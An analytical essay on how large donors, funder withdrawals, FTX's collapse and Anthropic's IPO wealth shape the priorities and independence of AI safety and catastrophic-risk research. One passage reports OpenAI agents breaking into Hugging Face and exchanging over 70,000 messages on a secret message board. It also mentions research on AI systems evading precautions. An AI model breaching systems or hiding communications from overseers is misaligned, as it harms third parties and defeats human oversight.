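The best-known complaint about funders' influence on the study of catastrophic risks came from two researchers in the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the study of human extinction and seemed to appeal to the field's main funders. People who hold this outlook think that technology could give our descendants far better lives than ours, that the best future has the most total wellbeing, and that the distant future should often count for more in our decisions than the present.

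These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. By that standard, extinction in a nuclear war next year and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. They think relying on an unusual moral view can distort which risks researchers study and which policies they recommend, though they do not claim that such a view must be wrong. They want the field to draw on a wider range of views and to let the public deliberate about its proposals.

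Cremer and Kemp's case that the field's outlook is unusual seems sound, though they had only limited surveys. Their evidence about funders' influence is weaker. They list the field's rich donors and note that Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, has published similar views. But Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk in 2002, long before Open Philanthropy existed, and in 2011 Karnofsky still doubted that the leading AI safety group deserved support. He was persuaded before he became a funder, so in this case the field's ideas influenced the funder. The grants may then have helped those ideas spread more than rival ones. Cremer and Kemp note that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total, while a paper with an alternative framework had 24, but that paper appeared only in 2018 and had much less time to be cited.

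Concern for distant descendants may also affect priorities less in practice than the philosophy suggests, because people who don't share that concern can still want to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone now alive.

The pair said afterwards that senior scholars had urged them not to publish, fearing that people would lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if leading figures were criticised. They said they did not know whether this fear was justified. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, said he was sorry they had been through this and publicly offered to find money for detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Others replied that the techno-utopian approach did not dominate the field, or that effective altruists were unusually open to criticism, and one asked for examples of other critics who had suffered for it. The answer was that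 there are few examples because frightened critics do not publish. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove. An anonymous survey could show whether researchers have dropped topics because of a funder.

### When a funder leaves

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped supporting several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had recommended to it. It published no list, but the work reportedly included the welfare of insects and wild animals, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and groups that promote careful reasoning. Moskovitz explained that every additional cause took up his attention and exposed him to criticism, so money was not his only constraint.

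Some of this work found other funders. Longview Philanthropy and two other funders invited proposals for research on AI consciousness in 2025, and Lightcone survived by asking its website's users for donations. But a donor's preferences had clearly overridden the judgement of the specialists who advised him. Coefficient Giving says that it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support, and that some conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit. It also tells other donors that it can usually find them projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. If that is right, $1 million from another donor could do as much good as $2 million to $5 million more from Good Ventures. But Coefficient is trying to attract those donors, so it has a reason to exaggerate the opportunity.

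The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear weapons policy did more damage, because the field had fewer alternatives. MacArthur had funded the field for more than 30 years and in some years supplied around half of its private funding. In 2015 it set a goal of ending the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminating stockpiles of it. Outside evaluators later saw no clear route to that goal, and in 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave after a last round of grants. By one common estimate, private funding for the field fell from about $50 million a year to about $30 million. MacArthur kept to its decision even after Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

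MacArthur's reasoning was reasonable, since a foundation that never abandons a failing plan wastes its money. But the evaluators had judged one ambitious goal, and the grantees also did work that was useful even if that goal was never reached, such as training experts and keeping up contacts with other nuclear powers. A foundation that supplies half of a field's money can't easily drop its strategy without harming the plans of other groups in the field.

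### Why protest gets so little

Nuclear policy also has the best figures on how foundations divide their money between experts and campaigners. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Is Foundation Grantmaking Biased?* describes Sada Aksartova's study of $193 million in peace grants from 212 American foundations between 1988 and 1996. Social movements and grassroots groups received 13.3%, or less than $3 million a year. The overwhelming majority went to universities and other elite institutions.

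Four foundations, including MacArthur, gave 68.3% of the money, and they spent a considerably smaller share on protest movements than the others did. If the same sum had come from more funders, these movements might have received more of it. Aksartova thinks foundations avoided the peace movement because it was politically controversial and because their standing depended on their links with respected institutions, but she did not show that this was the cause. Foundations may also have had few large movement groups to choose from, because the nuclear freeze campaign had collapsed by 1988.

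Foundations also have a legal reason for caution. American law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, which makes a research grant simpler to approve than a campaign. Much protest, however, does not count as lobbying.

People in AI safety often have to guess why a funder rejected an application. AI Safety Camp has organised part-time research projects since 2017, and one of its leaders has taken part in protests against AI companies. When Open Philanthropy declined to fund the camp, a supporter suggested that the foundation could not risk being associated with him. An Open Philanthropy staff member who had evaluated the camp replied that the protests had not affected the decision and would be unlikely to matter much in similar ones. If so, the supporter was wrong, but such guesses can still influence a field, because organisers who believe that protesting will lose them grants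 have a good reason not to protest.

The supporter also met dozens of people who liked the camp but took its lack of funding as a sign that something was wrong with it. One funder's refusal can thus lead other donors to refuse, even if they don't know the reason for it.

PauseAI's supporters think technical research gets too much of the money. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It says it was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some. The successful grants it describes went to research, policy work and training, and none went to a group that organises protests.

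### The case for a patient patron

In 2015 hardly any voters were asking their governments to pay for research on keeping AI under control, but a rich donor could fund it without waiting for them. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Legitimacy of Philanthropic Foundations* says foundations can take up farsighted issues that a short-sighted electorate would not let its government address. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, which suggests that prevention is one of those issues.

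Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety about eight years before Britain set up the first government institute for it. One of its grantees, Redwood Research, studies how to keep AI systems safe even when the systems try to get around the precautions, and the British institute now works on the same problem. A foundation can also employ people to judge such research. If a million donors each gave $20 and spent five minutes choosing a project, their choices would take more than 80,000 hours in total, about 40 years of full-time work, and most donors would still know less about the research than one specialist.

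Large donors can also absorb failed grants. The Garland Fund gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper that closed within months, and lost nearly $40,000 in bail when labour organisers fled to the Soviet Union. Witt calculates that about 3% of the money it spent went to the NAACP's lawsuits, which helped to produce one of the most important court decisions of the century. No charity could have used that record to appeal for donations. Francis sees the NAACP grant as capture, but it was also a risky grant to an organisation that other rich donors would not fund.

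This is a strong argument for having a large funder rather than none, which for years was the real choice in AI safety, but a weaker one for having only one large funder. The donor can also stop being patient at any time, as MacArthur's grantees discovered.

### What small donors would reward

Small donors would also steer these fields if they paid for them, and American politics gives some idea of how. In early 2021 the House of Representatives removed Marjorie Taylor Greene from her committees over her inflammatory statements, and she raised $3.2 million in three months, with an average gift of $32. In 2020 Amy McGrath raised over $90 million, much of it in small gifts, to run against the Republican leader Mitch McConnell in Kentucky, and lost by almost 20 points. Her donors evidently cared more about opposing McConnell than about her chances of winning.

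The law professor Richard Pildes argued in 2019 that small donors tend to reward candidates who are extreme or get a lot of attention. Other researchers have found that members of Congress who rely on small gifts are not reliably more extreme than those who rely on large ones, since big donors often have strong views too. The evidence that small donors reward attention is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reward extremism. In AI safety, a group with a frightening forecast and a famous opponent might raise far more than one that tests safety methods.

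If an AI charity earned their trust, small donors could avoid that outcome by leaving the choice of projects to its experts, as donors to cancer research already do.

### Two grantmakers or one twice as large

Some people in effective altruism argue that a field would do better with two independent foundations than with one twice the size. A group that one foundation rejects could then go to the other, and neither foundation's blind spots or scandals would affect everybody. The main objection is that harmful projects would also get a second chance. If any funder can pay for a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

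Suppose a foundation approves 70% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones, and that there is enough money for every project it approves.

| Arrangement | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation | 70% | 10% |
| Two that judge independently | 91% | 19% |
| Two that share one judgement half the time | 80.5% | 14.5% |
| Two that must both agree | 49% | 1% |

A second independent foundation funds another 21 of every 100 good projects and another nine of every 100 harmful ones. If equal numbers of each apply, adding the foundation is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as a good one does good. If nine good projects apply for every harmful one, the limit rises to 21 times. The case for two foundations is therefore strong for most research and training, and weaker for work that could itself cause a disaster, such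 as experiments with dangerous viruses.

The table also shows why the foundations need to think differently from one another. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them from the old one, and it would then duplicate the costs and repeat most of the decisions. Warren Buffett avoided those costs in 2006 by pledging most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of building a rival, although he has since said it will get nothing more after his death.

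On balance, the argument that large funders set a field's priorities is convincing for AI safety, where one foundation supplies most of the money and few of its grantees could replace that funding. Some people who make the argument advise donors or run small funds, so they would benefit if others accepted it.

### How to find out what the money changed

Funders may choose groups that already agree with them, so a list of grants cannot show whether they changed a field's priorities. A better test would compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. Suppose a foundation scores applications out of 100 and funds those with at least 70. The groups that scored 69 and 71 were probably much alike when they applied. If the funded groups are doing more technical research and less campaigning than the unfunded ones five years later, the grants are the likely reason. If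 the groups differ only in size, the foundation has influenced which ones grow but not their priorities.

Researchers could also study funders who left for reasons unrelated to the field. FTX's collapse in 2022 had nothing to do with the quality of its grantees' work, so researchers could compare what those grantees did next with what similar groups that had never relied on FTX did. MacArthur's departure is less useful because the foundation left partly over doubts about what its grants could achieve.

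Letters and drafts can show how a plan changed while a funder was discussing it, as they did for Francis. But the NAACP's papers are unusually complete, and historians had to wait decades to read them. For AI safety, foundations already have records that would settle whether large funders set the field's priorities, in their files of rejected applications. A foundation could let outside researchers study these files in confidence, without publishing the applicants' names.

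## Whether a field can stay independent of those who pay for it

A funder can put a charity's independence at risk even without influencing its priorities. The money may stop suddenly, the public may decide that the charity speaks for its funder, or the staff may avoid criticising the funder and the company that made the funder rich. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If an oil company paid a climate group ten years' income in advance, the group would not fear losing the money, but few people would trust its research on oil.

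### When a patron goes bankrupt

When FTX failed in November 2022, the staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had hired researchers expecting this money now had to pay their salaries without it.

Charities that had already received their grants could lose them too. Under American bankruptcy law, the people who wind up an insolvent company can often reclaim money it gave away in its last two years, even if the recipient didn't know anything was wrong, because creditors have a stronger claim to it than charities do. Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation for several effective altruist charities, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation that year. A charity that has already spent the grant must find the money elsewhere, and few donors want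 their gifts to go to a failed exchange's creditors.

A funder's fortune can also shrink without fraud. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, lost nearly two thirds of its market value in 2022. The week FTX failed, Open Philanthropy, which gives away a fortune made at Facebook, paused most new grants of the kind the Future Fund had made, so grantees could not count on the field's other large funder to replace the money immediately.

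### The charge of speaking for billionaires

In a September 2026 post on X, Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, called for a congressional investigation. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Bass wrote that the stake held by Moskovitz's foundation grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The foundation funds groups that publicise the dangers of AI and groups that hope to help regulate it. Bass concluded that all of these groups need Anthropic to prosper, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll".

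METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from employees of the leading ones. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, but not Moskovitz's foundation. It makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models, and it receives money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, so some AI wealth may reach it indirectly. These ties are a much weaker reason to doubt its independence than direct funding from the companies would be.

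*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the broader suspicion that warnings about AI serve the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The heads of AI companies also gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that company money did not create the worry, but it can't show whether a particular think tank would recommend the same law if somebody else paid its staff.

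Critics can damage a group's reputation without showing that money changed anyone's mind. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic announced a charitable fund, a former White House official circulated a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive. In the post, Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. A think tank that takes money from such a donor may have to answer for the donor's opinions on subjects unrelated to AI.

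Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism. It says that who funds a policy group affects the group's influence, so a conservative group gains from having recognisably conservative funders, and a group that works on European policy gains from having European ones. More varied funders would answer the complaint that AI policy groups speak for one faction, but they would not satisfy people who object to billionaires of any party.

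### New fortunes from AI

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that 80% was worth $112 billion at that valuation, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The founders' stakes therefore averaged about $20 billion each. In January, Forbes had estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

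| Source of money | Holding | Approximate value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their Anthropic equity | $112 billion | The seven founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares | $75 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion | The foundation, which also appoints OpenAI's board |

The first two values use Anthropic's offer price, and they changed quickly. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By 24 November its shares had fallen below the $83 offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Four days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At exactly $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion, compared with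 $131 billion at the end of the first day.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also become large donors, though many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health, and nobody knows how much will reach AI safety.

Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that Anthropic's fund still needed shareholder approval in late October. Critics quoted in the article see such pledges as an attempt to win goodwill while the public worries about AI. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), the fund will be a company that Anthropic owns outright. Unlike a private foundation, it will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. Anthropic promises to report on the fund's work and not to use its shares for lobbying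 or political gifts. An inspection of Anthropic paid for by the fund would hardly be independent, though the fund could pay for malaria drugs without any obvious conflict of interest.

### Whether scrutiny follows share prices

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to help investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They examined how thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

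Eight months earlier, Redwood had received $36,566,000 from Coefficient Giving. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that outside scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The next large gifts to groups like Redwood will similarly depend on share prices, because they will come from people who own shares in the companies these groups examine. If those shares crash, the money for scrutiny will shrink just when a struggling company might be tempted to spend less on safety.

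Redwood's grant fits this argument only loosely, because most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook. Redwood's patrons had also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so any conflict of interest in the OpenAI investigation would have given Redwood a reason to be harsh on OpenAI rather than lenient. An investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence.

Future funding depends on how fast donors give as well as on share prices. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy, and assumed they would give away 10% a year. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have usually given 1% or 1.5% a year.

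| Value of the shares meant for charity | Yearly gifts at 1.5% | At 5%, the usual minimum for a private foundation | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 billion (prices halve) | $2.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $18.5 billion |
| $370 billion | $5.6 billion | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |
| $740 billion (prices double) | $11.1 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion |

Even the smallest sum in the table would pay for 75 grants the size of Redwood's every year. So outside scrutiny could survive a crash if donors protect that small part of their giving. But a group that doubles its staff during a boom may still have to lay people off in a slump.

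Recipients of the money Anthropic employees plan to give are less likely than FTX's grantees to have to return it. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pandemics, argues that nobody would reclaim gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

### Reluctance to criticise

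Medicine has the best evidence on whether money affects the judgement of people who test a company's products. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI.

Some groups have good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic's employees. The company's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the policy's revision, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviews. A nonprofit that accepted Anthropic shares would have a financial interest in the company until it sold them, and it might still hope for more donations afterward.

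Personal ties make this harder to manage. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Many of the foundation's current staff also have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally, but charities they support may still gain when the company does.

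Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. But foundations avoided protest groups long before Anthropic existed, so Coefficient could have refused without that motive.

Open criticism is also plentiful. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the AI it warns about. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Transformer and Asterisk both receive money from Coefficient and have published criticism of its influence.

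These examples show that AI wealth hasn't silenced the whole field, but they don't show how many people have kept quiet. Those who speak out may be the people with the least chance of a grant.

### Berger's defence

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends its role on practical grounds in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Smith (2026). He says that governments move too slowly to build safeguards for AI and that companies should not regulate themselves. Government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy trains. He thinks Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic money.

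Berger was asked about the impression that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation". He replied that it definitely isn't and that it has less personal stake in the rivalry between the AI companies. He also expects most new donors to make their own choices, and told Asterisk that he expected them to defer to organisations like his on well under half of the money, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls about half of it and will decide for itself.

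Berger also thinks philanthropy should help those whom voters and markets neglect. A malaria vaccine, for example, mostly benefits people who cannot vote in American elections or pay drug companies enough to develop it. He thinks billionaires give for much the same reason as anyone else, to act on a personal idea of what is good. Reich replies that large gifts are a form of power. If Bill Gates sees a documentary about a foreign school curriculum, he can pay to try it in American schools, which most people cannot do. Reich accepts philanthropy as a way to pay for long experiments, provided the public can then decide whether to adopt the results.

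Berger makes a convincing case for paying for outside scrutiny before governments do, but the argument is weaker on independence, because Redwood could need philanthropy without needing so much from one foundation. Coefficient's main donors also had a large stake in Anthropic, even if Coefficient's staff did not.

### Limits, matches and shared decisions

The simplest protection is to refuse certain money. METR's founder, Barnes, explained that it once allowed gifts from individual AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now accepts no gifts from them. Other groups disclose their funders instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to the research group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. The list lets readers see the group's dependence on its funders but does not reduce it.

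Limiting each funder's share of a group's budget goes further. If the limit is half, the group keeps at least half of its income when any one funder leaves. But to accept Redwood's $36.6 million under this limit, a group would have to raise the same amount elsewhere, about 20 times what MIRI's 350 donors gave in its 2025 appeal. Many groups would have to stay small. The limit also fails if the other funders own shares in the same companies.

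Coefficient has sometimes offered to match other gifts dollar for dollar to encourage grantees to find new donors, but a grantee that loses a donor also loses the match. Matching can also deepen dependence on a company. Anthropic gave $3 for every $1 that some early employees donated, so three quarters of the money charities received this way came from the company.

Another option is regranting, in which a funder gives several people budgets to distribute as they choose. An applicant can criticise the funder and still win a grant from one of these regrantors. The regrantors themselves may be wary of offending the funder, though, because they want another budget next year.

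A pooled fund combines many donors' money and lets a panel decide how to spend it. If ten donors contribute equally and one goes bankrupt, the fund loses a tenth of its income, but if all ten own Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price could shrink all their gifts at once. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said Coefficient had directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Drawing on more donors spreads the risk of losing funding, but it also gives Coefficient's staff control over more money. A fund would be more independent of both its donors and Coefficient's staff if its panel members served fixed terms and donors could not take their money back.

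### Endowments and public money

An endowment gives a group more freedom than a yearly grant because the patron has already handed over the money. A group that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs about $900 million to spend $36 million a year. An endowment of that size is less than 1% of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the offer price. The group would have to sell any AI shares and buy a mix of other investments, or its income would still depend on the companies it studies.

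A group with an endowment could criticise its patron for decades without losing its income, but it would also keep that income if its work were poor. Locking up so much money would be hard to justify if dangerous AI is only a few years away. A patron could instead pay five years' costs in advance, which would protect the group for long enough to finish an investigation that is awkward for the patron.

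Governments can also fund the field. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Public money does not depend on one family's opinions, but a new government can cut it, and fear of a hostile White House may make an agency as careful as fear of a donor would. Governments may also pass on company money, as the British institute does with OpenAI's £5.6 million for alignment research.

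A levy would fund oversight without letting the companies that pay it control the money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, which cannot withhold payment because they dislike an inspection. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for outside inspectors, whose income would be steadier if the law based the levy on computing power rather than share prices. The companies would still have reason to lobby for a low rate.

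### The public support test

American tax law gives charities a reason to seek more than one donor. Charities commonly avoid being classed as private foundations by getting at least a third of their support from the public, measured over five years. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The table shows how this works for a charity that receives $1 million over the five years, where each donor's gifts count for at most $20,000.

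| Who gives the $1 million | Public support | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| One patron gives everything | $20,000 (2%) | No |
| One patron gives $900,000, and 1,000 people give $100 each | $120,000 (12%) | No |
| One patron gives $680,000, and 3,200 people give $100 each | $340,000 (34%) | Yes |
| Seventeen rich donors give equal amounts | $340,000 (34%) | Yes |
| Another publicly supported charity gives everything | $1,000,000 (100%) | Yes |

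A charity with 12% public support can still qualify under a second test, which requires at least 10% and evidence that the charity is trying to attract more. A charity that fails both tests for long enough becomes a private foundation. It then pays tax on its investment income, and its donors get less generous tax deductions. It also faces heavy penalties for lobbying, which could cripple a policy group.

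Small gifts can therefore protect a charity's legal status. In the example, each $100 from a small donor allows the charity to accept about $219 from its patron and still pass the test. But the charity would also pass if the gifts came from 17 millionaires instead of 3,200 ordinary people.

The table's last row shows the easiest way to pass. Many rich people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go. Because the charity legally owns the money, its grants can count in full, unless the donor gave the money on condition that it go to a particular group. The tax authorities said in 2017 that they were considering a rule to treat such grants as coming from the original donor.

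MATS's *Financial Transparency* page gives an example of such routes. In 2025 the research training programme received $11.8 million from Coefficient through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.6 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which run donor-advised funds. There are ordinary administrative reasons to give this way, and MATS names Coefficient openly. But passing the test is weak evidence of independence, because a charity can depend on one funder and still look publicly supported.

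### What members can buy

Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, takes no government money for its research and campaigns, and most of its income comes from individuals. It has reason to be strict, because in 1967 the public learned that the British government had secretly helped pay for its work with political prisoners in Rhodesia, and its founder, Peter Benenson, resigned.

Forty years later Amnesty decided to support access to abortion in some cases, such as after rape. A Vatican cardinal urged Catholics to stop donating, but Amnesty kept the policy. An organisation whose only patron was Catholic might not have been able to. Greenpeace, which takes no company money, can likewise attack an oil company without risking a grant.

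This independence comes both from small donors and from the two organisations' refusal to take money that would compromise them, which they can afford because they have many supporters. A group with 10,000 members would still have to worry about a corporate sponsor who paid 90% of its costs.

Members have opinions too. If Greenpeace concluded that nuclear power was safe, it could lose people who had joined to oppose it. Members can also lose interest together, as donors to the World Health Organization's Covid fund did. A group with 10,000 members who each pay $100 a year can ignore any one of them, but it loses $300,000 a year if 3,000 leave when the news changes.

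Membership dues suit a small watchdog better than technical research. Replacing Redwood's grant in a single year would take $100 each from 366,000 people, few of whom could judge the research they were paying for. A watchdog with five employees might need only $750,000 a year, or 7,500 members at the same rate. It could not run experiments on the newest AI models, and its members might reward it for alarming accusations. But it could investigate who funds the groups that run those experiments, and criticise Coefficient or Anthropic without risking its income.
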